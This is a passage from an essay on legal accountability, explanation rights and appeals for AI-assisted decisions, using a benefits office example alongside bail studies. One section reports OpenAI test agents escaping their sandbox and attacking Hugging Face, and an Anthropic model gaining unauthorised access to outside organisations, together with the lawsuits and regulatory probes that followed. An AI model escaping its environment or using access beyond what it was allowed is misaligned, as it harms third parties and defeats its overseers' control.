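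The directive also offers some protection against moral crumple zones. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A forklift maker could not pay the injured colleague less because the driver braked late, although it might try to recover part of the money from others.

The directive will rarely help people who are wrongly refused benefits. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as missed payments. An applicant who became ill after an eviction would have to show that the model was defective, meaning unsafe, a term that fits poorly when software applies an income limit wrongly. A city that only uses the model is also not its manufacturer. The applicant's better options are an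 appeal, a claim against the public authority under national law and, if the office broke the GDPR, compensation under its Article 82.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so each country's own rules still govern these claims.

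The proposal had serious weaknesses. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that it protected commercial secrets better than claimants and still left claimants with a heavy burden of proof. It also excluded systems in which a human took part in the decision, which gave companies a reason to add a nominal human. The paper connects this exclusion with Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm their algorithms do. In the benefits office, the clerk's click would probably have put the refusal outside the directive.

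### The break-in by OpenAI's agents

In the benefits office, people tend to blame the clerk. When OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, no human had approved each step, so it was tempting to blame the machines. Constantino had warned a year earlier that describing AI as fully autonomous could help developers and deployers escape responsibility.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested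 them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

The suit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Like Kiener's argument, California's focuses on earlier choices instead of the moment of the attack. But California also alleges fault, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court disagrees, OpenAI might owe the public an explanation but pay no penalty. The company says it has improved safety since the summer.

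The case also shows why it matters whether the law requires a company to explain an incident. California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other authorities then used their general powers. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence, as Park reported for the news site Forkast. In August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Preserving evidence comes first because a company can hand over only the logs it still has.

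The European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the information they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Anthropic received a request because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

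*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. OpenAI was testing experimental models, so it has a plausible case under Article 2(8).

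The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. An escape fits that description poorly, though one could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached another company's computers. The Commission may do better to rely on the duties that companies have for powerful models already on sale, which include managing systemic risks and keeping the models secure. It would then have to connect the failures in testing to those models.

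If the exemption does apply, the Act would cover a company that sells a benefits model but not one whose unreleased agents attack a stranger. Legislators probably wanted to spare researchers paperwork over experiments that stay in the laboratory. Article 2(8) still requires such testing to comply with other EU law, but prosecutors, courts and data protection authorities would have to investigate, and they have less expertise in AI than the AI Office.

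### Who answers for which failure

The table applies these ideas to the benefits office and the OpenAI case. It shows who owes the explanation, which is a separate matter from who pays. In several rows, more than one party is fully answerable.

| Failure | Who answers | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model mishandles irregular earnings and the company didn't warn the city | The software company | Its test results and error reports |
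| The company gave a warning and the city used the model on those files anyway | The head of the office | Instructions for use, approval of the settings |
| Clerks have too little time to find errors | The head of the office, and the council if it refused the money | Staffing plan, budget minutes, seeded-error results |
| A clerk with enough time approves files unread | The clerk, and the manager who failed to notice | Review times compared with those of colleagues |
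| An update undoes a clerk's override | The software company | Log of the file from click to payment order |
| An agent follows instructions that left out something important | The official who wrote or approved them | Past versions of the instructions, inspection reports |
| An agent ignores adequate instructions | The company that supplied it, and the city if it kept using the agent after noticing | Test runs, log written outside the agent |
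| Nobody can reconstruct a decision | Whoever controlled the missing log | Contract, retention schedule |
| Everyone did their job and an applicant still suffered harm | The head of the office, without blame | The precautions the office took beforehand |
| Agents escape from a test and attack another organisation | The company that ran the test | Design of the test environment, monitoring records, earlier warnings |

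## Giving people reasons and a working way to contest a decision

The self-employed applicant in the example still has no money. The model compared her March income of €2,100 with the €1,400 limit, but the limit applies to her six-month average, which was €1,100. The clerk missed the mistake. She could catch it herself, but only if the office tells her what it relied on, and somebody must then have the power to correct it.

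### The rights to an explanation and a challenge

Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that a contract requires or that the person has consented to. It gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It does not cover solely automated decisions that a statute authorises, the exception a benefits office would probably use. According to a recital, the safeguards in such a statute should include an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, but recitals only guide interpretation. If a clerk really decides, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has to rely on national administrative law, which normally allows appeals against refused benefits.

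People can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore entitles anyone subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

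The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the software doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

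Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets freed it from disclosing more. Under the judgment, an organisation that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because it fixed the outcome in advance. The benefits supplier's claim that its model's workings are secret would therefore not be enough on its own to deny access.

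The right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court had already ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, so by the time of the judgment the customer had waited more than five years for an explanation about a €10 phone contract.

Article 15(1)(h) also leaves a gap, because an office that adds a genuine human approval step may no longer owe the explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the article applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in nearly any Annex III field. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

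Article 86 does not create a right to contest the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That requirement would match the Court of Justice's reasoning about the GDPR, but it isn't in the wording of Article 86.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Before this summer's amendments, Sozialministerium (2025), the Austrian social ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on that day, but that the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now start in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so it appears to apply already.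 A city could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The benefits office would do well to give the explanations anyway, since an appeal requires much of the same information.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes: justification, recourse and contestability.

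Justification concerns whether using the model is defensible at all. The supplier and the city have to show that it is reliable and fair across all applicants, and experts have to check their evidence. Even an excellent justification doesn't show that the model was right about the self-employed applicant.

Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. It treats the first decision as correct. Based on the model, the advice to her would be to keep her income below €1,400 every month. If she followed it, she would turn down €700 of work to qualify for a benefit she is already entitled to.

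Contestability is about changing a decision the organisation has already made. Huang and Grote describe the relationship as adversarial, because the person suspects a mistake and the organisation may prefer not to find one. Recourse advice has to concern things people can change, such as savings or work experience. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as age or race, so an office that gives only recourse advice won't tell an applicant that the result depended on her nationality.

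Huang and Grote also separate evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough information to trigger a review.

### How the explanation methods work

Suppose the benefits model scores each application from 0 to 1 and proposes refusing any below 0.50. The self-employed applicant scores 0.22.

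A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the application that would have changed the result. Software usually finds one by trying many changes and looking for the smallest one that leads to a different decision. The software doesn't need access to the model's internals. In her case the explanation might be: "If your income in March had been €1,400 instead of €2,100, we would have granted your application."

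*Local feature-importance methods* estimate how much each piece of information raises or lowers the score in cases close to hers. LIME, a common one, creates many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula might give −0.04 for each extra €100 earned in March and zero for income in the other months. Earning €700 less in March would add 0.28 to her score and bring it to 0.50, in line with the counterfactual. A reviewer should be suspicious of the zero, since the rules give all six months the same weight.

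A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same decision in similar cases whatever the other details are. Here it might find that the model refuses nearly everyone with a month above €1,400.

### Why an explanation seldom overturns a decision

These explanations are most interesting when they conflict with common sense. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that even a clear conflict gives a person too little ground to overturn the decision. Their argument depends on distinguishing the decision an organisation made from two decisions it should have made:

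| Decision | Definition | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d\*(i) = y | Grant if the applicant is in fact entitled |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Grant if people with her true details are likely enough to be entitled |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Grant if the model's estimate, from the details on file, is high enough |

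Here y is 1 if applicant i is entitled and 0 if she isn't, and a decision of 1 means that the office grants support. Her true details are x, and the details on file, which may contain mistakes, are x̃. The true probability that someone with details x is entitled is p(x), and p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability. The cut-off τ reflects how much risk of error the organisation accepts.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A bank might refuse someone who would have repaid the loan but whose details look just like those of people who default. That refusal is normatively wrong but epistemically correct. Both kinds of correctness are judged by the organisation's own standards, so neither kind of contestability covers the objection that a bank's income limit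 is itself unjust.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained on German credit records. It refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan easier to get, and requests this similar should get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal should stand.

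The model in this example was poor and fitted its training data too closely. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example therefore illustrates the logic but does not show how often a good model would behave this way.

A conflict with LIME is even weaker evidence. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the true probability rises from 50% to 70% across a group of similar people while the model's estimate falls from 100% to 60%. The model has the trend backwards, but all its estimates are above the 50% cut-off, so it correctly approves everyone in the group.

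The same difficulty arises in the benefits office. Suppose a second applicant also earned €2,100 in March but €1,300 in each of the other five months. The model refuses her too and gives the same counterfactual about March. Both women can use the explanation to show that the model applies the wrong test, which should get each of them a review. But the second woman's average is €1,433, so on these figures her refusal is right and only the first woman is owed money.

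This argument is about accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. An explanation can provide much stronger grounds for contesting a decision when it reveals a forbidden reason. Huang and Grote point out that someone who learns she would have got an interview if she were white may need no further evidence to demand that the employer revoke its decision. She doesn't have to prove that she was the best candidate, because the employer had no right to consider her race.

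### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: equally good models that give different results for the person, wrong input data, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

Models can disagree because their developers make some choices for convenience or at random, such as the random numbers with which training starts. Suppose the supplier trains 100 models by the same procedure and varies only such choices. All of them do about equally well on test cases, but 62 would refuse the self-employed applicant and 38 would grant her application. If the right decision is to grant it, 62 models are wrong about her, and if the right decision is to refuse it, 38 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random from this procedure has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

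chance of error ≥ min(share of models that grant, share of models that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues call this disagreement *predictive multiplicity*. The formula assumes that the details on file are correct and that nobody has a good reason to trust the chosen model more than the others. A 38% chance of error is a very good reason to review the refusal, but it doesn't seem to be enough to reverse it without looking at the file, since the office would then also pay many people who don't qualify. Agreement between the models wouldn't prove that the refusal was right. If all 100 had learned from old files in which staff looked only at the best month, they would all make the same mistake, and the formula would give a zero chance of error.

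She has a stronger case if the input data is wrong. Suppose she earned €1,200 in March, but somebody swapped the first two digits and recorded €2,100. She sends in a bank statement, the office runs the model again with the right figure, and the model now recommends granting the application. The office could then defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. She can use this kind of evidence only if she can see the figures on file. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts. Showing the applicant the bank's record would reveal the error, while a counterfactual might concern something else.

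A model can also leave out a fact because it wasn't designed to consider it. Suppose that €600 of the second applicant's March income was a client's repayment for materials she had bought, that the rules don't count such repayments as income, and that the application form had no box for them. Without the €600, her average falls from €1,433 to €1,333, and she is entitled to support. The model's proposal was reasonable given what was on file, but the office should reverse the refusal once it knows about the repayment.

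Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. They prove that decisions based on more facts are on average at least as accurate as those based on fewer, provided the decision-maker knows exactly how each fact changes the probabilities, which an office seldom does. The model wasn't trained on receipts for materials, so a person has to judge them, and the applicant has to explain why they matter. She will also choose which receipts to send, so the reviewer needs a way to check them.

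In the first applicant's original case, the data are correct and no fact is missing. She can win by adding up six numbers and showing that her average is under the limit. Freiesleben and colleagues built their account for predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, where nobody can know the right answer at the time. But eligibility rules usually determine the right answer, so an applicant who has the rule and the figures can often show directly that the refusal was wrong.

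Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would let people submit new facts, and access to their data would let them find wrong figures. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include the results of test queries and any disagreement between models. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives some support to including test queries, because the court accepted that an explanation could describe how different data would have changed the result. The judgment gives less support to a right to know about disagreement between models, because the court required an explanation of the procedure the agency actually applied, and the supplier's other 99 models played no part in the refusal.

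Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training 100 models and reading every new document would cost money, but reply that an organisation perhaps shouldn't automate decisions if it can't give people what they need to contest them. They also assume that both parties want the right answer. A benefits office has a legal duty to want it, but also has a backlog of cases and a limited budget. They leave open who should supply the evidence when interests conflict.

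### Letting applicants question the model

Any refusal has many true counterfactuals, and whoever chooses which ones to give the applicant can steer her away from the useful ones. For example, the office could truthfully tell her that it would have granted support if she had three children. Researchers call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

Giving people every counterfactual is impractical. To rule out discrimination, the office would have to check combinations of protected characteristics, because a model might treat white men better without favouring white people or men in general. With one alternative value for each characteristic, five characteristics produce 31 combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023.

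Huang and Grote propose letting the applicant put her own hypothetical cases to the model, up to a fixed number, say ten. Suppose she first enters an income of €1,300 in all six months, and the model grants the application. That hypothetical applicant earns more than she does on average and is clearly entitled under the rules, so her own refusal must be wrong. This result is much stronger than an ordinary counterfactual because she knows the model decided the comparison case correctly. In another query, she could change only her nationality.

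With unlimited queries, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Protecting privacy therefore requires a limit, but a limit makes it more likely that an applicant will run out of queries before finding the error. Some people may also use what they learn to game the system, and those who are already well off are better placed to do so. In the benefits office, the risk of gaming depends on the model. Income limits are public, so applicants can learn them without harm, but a dishonest applicant could query a fraud detection model to learn how to avoid a check.

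Many people also won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over software that used personality test results. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it could affect the test or that the test mattered for the job. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing caseworkers who know the model and the field to help people choose their queries. They accept that this would cost money and would hold software to a higher standard than many human decision-makers meet.

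The office could give applicants ten queries each and let caseworkers run as many as they need on an applicant's behalf. Caseworkers would have a duty of confidentiality, which reduces the privacy risk, and after a few dozen appeals they would know where the model tends to fail.

### What an appeal needs

Most people who need income support can't wait for a court. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. Their case study was a French algorithm that flags possible welfare fraud. They distinguish challenges in court from challenges through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. A good internal appeals process works outside the courts and can also help people who never appealed.

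The figures in this table are illustrative:

| Part of the appeal | What the benefits office does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sends a letter with the rule, the figures used, the model's role and how to appeal | 18 of 20 recent applicants can explain why the office refused them and what they can do |
| Access to the record | Sends the applicant her file and the logged reasons within three working days | Time from request to delivery |
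| Independent reviewer | Gives the appeal to someone outside the team that refused her, who can grant support | Share of planted wrong refusals that the reviewer reverses |
| Deadlines | Allows two months to appeal and decides within two weeks, or two days if she can't buy food | Share of decisions on time |
| Remedy | Pays what it owes and corrects the record | Days from the decision to the payment |
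| Feedback | Looks for other refusals with the same fault and informs the supplier | Refusals reopened after each successful appeal |

The letter comes first because people need to see a mistake before they can appeal it. If the letter said only "Income above limit", the self-employed applicant would have no reason to object, since she did earn a lot in March. If it lists her six monthly incomes and includes the rule that the office grants support when the average is no more than €1,400, she can find the mistake in a minute. The office can write this letter without explaining the model. It should take the figures from her file and the rule from the legislation, because the model's stated reason may not be the real one.

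To avoid automation bias, the reviewer should read the file and record a view before seeing the model's proposal or the clerk's approval. The reviewer also needs the authority to order payment and enough time to phone an employer or look at receipts. The reviewer should report to someone other than the manager whose clerks made the refusals, because that manager has an interest in low reversal rates.

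The office could also pay provisional support to people with no other income while it decides their appeals. A two-week deadline limits how much it loses on appeals that fail. Correcting the record matters too, because a wrong figure left on file could lead to another refusal when the person next applies.

An upheld appeal should also help other people affected by the same mistake. If the reviewer traces the mistake to version 4.2 of the model, the office can search its records for other refusals with the same fault, and it might find 40. Those applicants may have less time, less confidence or a weaker command of the language than the woman who appealed, and they shouldn't each have to discover the mistake themselves. The reviewer still has to check each file, since some of the 40, like the second applicant, will have an average above the limit.

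### Appeal rates and contestability scores

There is little evidence on how often people appeal automated decisions or how often they win. Freiesleben et al. and Huang and Grote argue about what should count as good evidence, but they don't measure appeals or success rates. An office can collect its own figures, but it has to interpret them carefully.

With two-minute reviews, the benefits office refuses 855 people a month, 90 of them (about 11%) wrongly. Suppose 20% of those 90 people appeal, and 5% of the other 765. The office receives about 56 appeals, 18 of them justified. If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, 32% succeed, which is about three times the share of refusals that are wrong. The failure of the other two thirds is no reason for a manager to be satisfied, because 72 people with a good case never appealed.

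At 45 minutes each, the 56 appeals also take 42 hours a month, more than the 33 hours the office now spends reviewing refusals before they go out.

To find out whether people who were wrongly refused are appealing, the office has to look for those who didn't. Carefully re-examining 200 randomly chosen refusals would turn up about 21 wrong ones. The office would pay the people affected, and could then see how many had appealed and ask the others why they hadn't. They may not have understood the letter, or may have assumed the computer was right.

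Researchers have also tried to measure contestability from a system's design. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1, which they calculate from eight properties. One of their examples is a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays:

| Property | Weight | Score of the X-ray system | Contribution |
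|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to challenges | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards against retaliation | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adapting after challenges | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of challenging | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
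| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The table is useful as a checklist. Its points for ease of challenging a decision cover practical matters that an engineer can easily forget, such as help in several languages, fee waivers and fixed deadlines.

The total score is much less useful. In the X-ray example, only clinicians can challenge a result. Patients have no formal appeal and aren't told that they have a right to contest, yet the system scores more than half the maximum. With these weights, a fully explainable, logged and audited system that nobody could challenge would score 0.59. Explainability counts for more than openness and ease of challenging combined, which is hard to defend if explanations seldom overturn decisions. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on subjective judgements and may not apply to every field, and they let users choose other weights.

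Their formal definition of contestability also includes how often challenges succeed for the group with the lowest success rate, but the eight-property score leaves this out. The benefits office could measure it, along with the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. If 18 of the 90 wrongly refused applicants (20%) appeal and the reviewer recognises 90% of the justified cases, about 16 people get their money. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 18, while a clearer letter that doubled the number of justified appeals would raise it to about 32 with the original reviewer.

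## Deciding what to do when the demands conflict

A clear letter and a careful appeal reviewer would improve any arrangement, but the benefits office still has to choose one. If clerks spend two minutes on every proposed refusal, 90 wrong refusals a month remain. If they spend ten minutes on each file that a machine monitor flags, 42 remain, but 814 people get a refusal that no human has considered.

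The totals don't show who gains and who loses from the switch. Suppose two-minute reviews catch 40% of the errors, whether or not the monitor would have flagged the file. Of the 135 entitled applicants whom the monitor flags, the clerks would pay 54 after two-minute reviews and 108 after ten-minute ones. Of the 15 it misses, they would pay six after two-minute reviews and none under the new arrangement. The switch therefore helps 54 households a month and harms six. The office can't tell which six, but each could truthfully complain that a clerk would have found the mistake by reviewing the file.

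### Oversight as a means to better outcomes

On one view, human oversight is worth having only if it improves results. Sterz and colleagues assume from the outset that oversight should not be an end in itself. This view favours the monitor. An applicant who is entitled to the money but doesn't know how the monitor would treat her file would presumably prefer a 72% chance of getting it to a 40% chance.

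Requiring humans to make decisions can lead to worse results. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. He would still bar machines from decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict or where a moral judgement is needed. The Regulatory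 Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses the proposal and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time.

The best objection is that counting errors leaves out how the state treats the person. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people also ask whether power is exercised rightfully, under rules they recognise, for reasons they can follow and with a way to challenge the result. An accurate system can fail on all of these. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which people tend to overlook when they argue from human error.

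A defender of the outcome view can reply that the two-minute arrangement also has victims, since the 54 households it fails could complain just as truthfully that a better-run office would have paid them. That seems right about the six, but it doesn't answer Abiri, because an applicant can be given no reasons or hearing under either arrangement. Abiri's standard also has a weakness, because he defines legitimacy by what people believe, and an office might persuade them with a friendly letter while still making bad decisions.

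### A right to a human decision

On the opposing view, the state owes people a human decision, or at least a hearing, whatever the error rate. One reason is dignity, since someone with power over a person's livelihood should have to consider that person. Another is that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities explain them clearly and show neutrality and respect, according to research on procedural justice that Abiri cites.

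Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known legal expression of this view, and American courts have taken similar positions. Huq cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be used as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

The AI Act partly supports both sides. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* interprets its oversight rules as a deliberate choice to put human autonomy first, despite doubts about whether people can oversee machines that outperform them. Support for this reading comes from the recitals, which mention dignity and autonomy. But *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the Act doesn't explicitly make autonomy the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14(2), the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The binding text is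 therefore closer to the outcome view, although fundamental rights include more than correct results.

Shany (2023) asks whether a right to a human decision could qualify as a new human right. He compares the case for it with the ways lawmakers and campaigners justified earlier rights, which were moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. These criteria mostly describe how past rights won acceptance, so a right could meet all of them and still be a bad idea.

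The most damaging objection is that a human decision can lack everything that was supposed to make it valuable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city. The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

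AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result. A human referee who agreed would only need to sign it, while one who disagreed could revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

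In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should foster human agency by other means. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, which could be one such means. A right to be heard by someone who can change the result seems much easier to defend than a right to have a human click a button, although it depends on people using it.

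Neither view gives much support to the two-minute reviews. They leave too many errors uncorrected to satisfy the outcome view, and anyone who cares about dignity should doubt that a hurried click counts as considering someone's case.

### What happens when people override an algorithm

Both views depend partly on how people use the power to disagree. The best field evidence comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

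Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

Comparing raw results would confuse leniency with skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also could not observe what detained people would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from differences between lenient and strict judges.

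Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

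The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience, but they made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race, than the less skilled judges did. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

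A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in 948 of them, selected at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. Following the tool every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

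Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they make the comparison. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas the Wisconsin study used the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank defendants well and still give bad advice because someone set its cut-off too strictly, and in that case people do good by overriding it.

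Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and find that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and in one Virginia study the tool's influence declined over time. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but judges are independent and used to disagreeing with people. A benefits clerk with a backlog of cases and a manager to answer to is in a weaker position to disagree with a tool. Most of the tools reviewed are also simple statistical formulas, so a current AI model might outperform more of the judges than these tools do.

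People can also override a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for instance because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

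These studies give the benefits office reason to measure whether its clerks' overrides are right and to be wary of general claims about human judgement. The office can't pick out its best clerks by how often they override or how long they have worked there. But it can find out which facts the successful overrides relied on and put those facts on every clerk's screen.

### Consistency and the individual case

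In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, even though the court assigned cases almost at random. A defendant's release could therefore depend on which judge got the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another bail study in which judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate those judges did better at reducing crime than they did, probably because it left out some of the random day-to-day variation in their decisions.

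Software treats identical files identically, which is an advantage, but people with identical files can be in different circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has an undiagnosed condition or looks after siblings. Applying the same standard to everyone would penalise that student for something the marks don't show. Huq retells the story of an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

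Much of this conflict disappears once the benefits office separates finding the facts from applying the rule. The income limit leaves no room for discretion, so a clerk who feels sorry for one applicant shouldn't pay her and refuse the next. The clerk should give individual attention to establishing what each applicant earned. A model that compares only March income with the limit treats applicants consistently but can misjudge those whose earnings are irregular.

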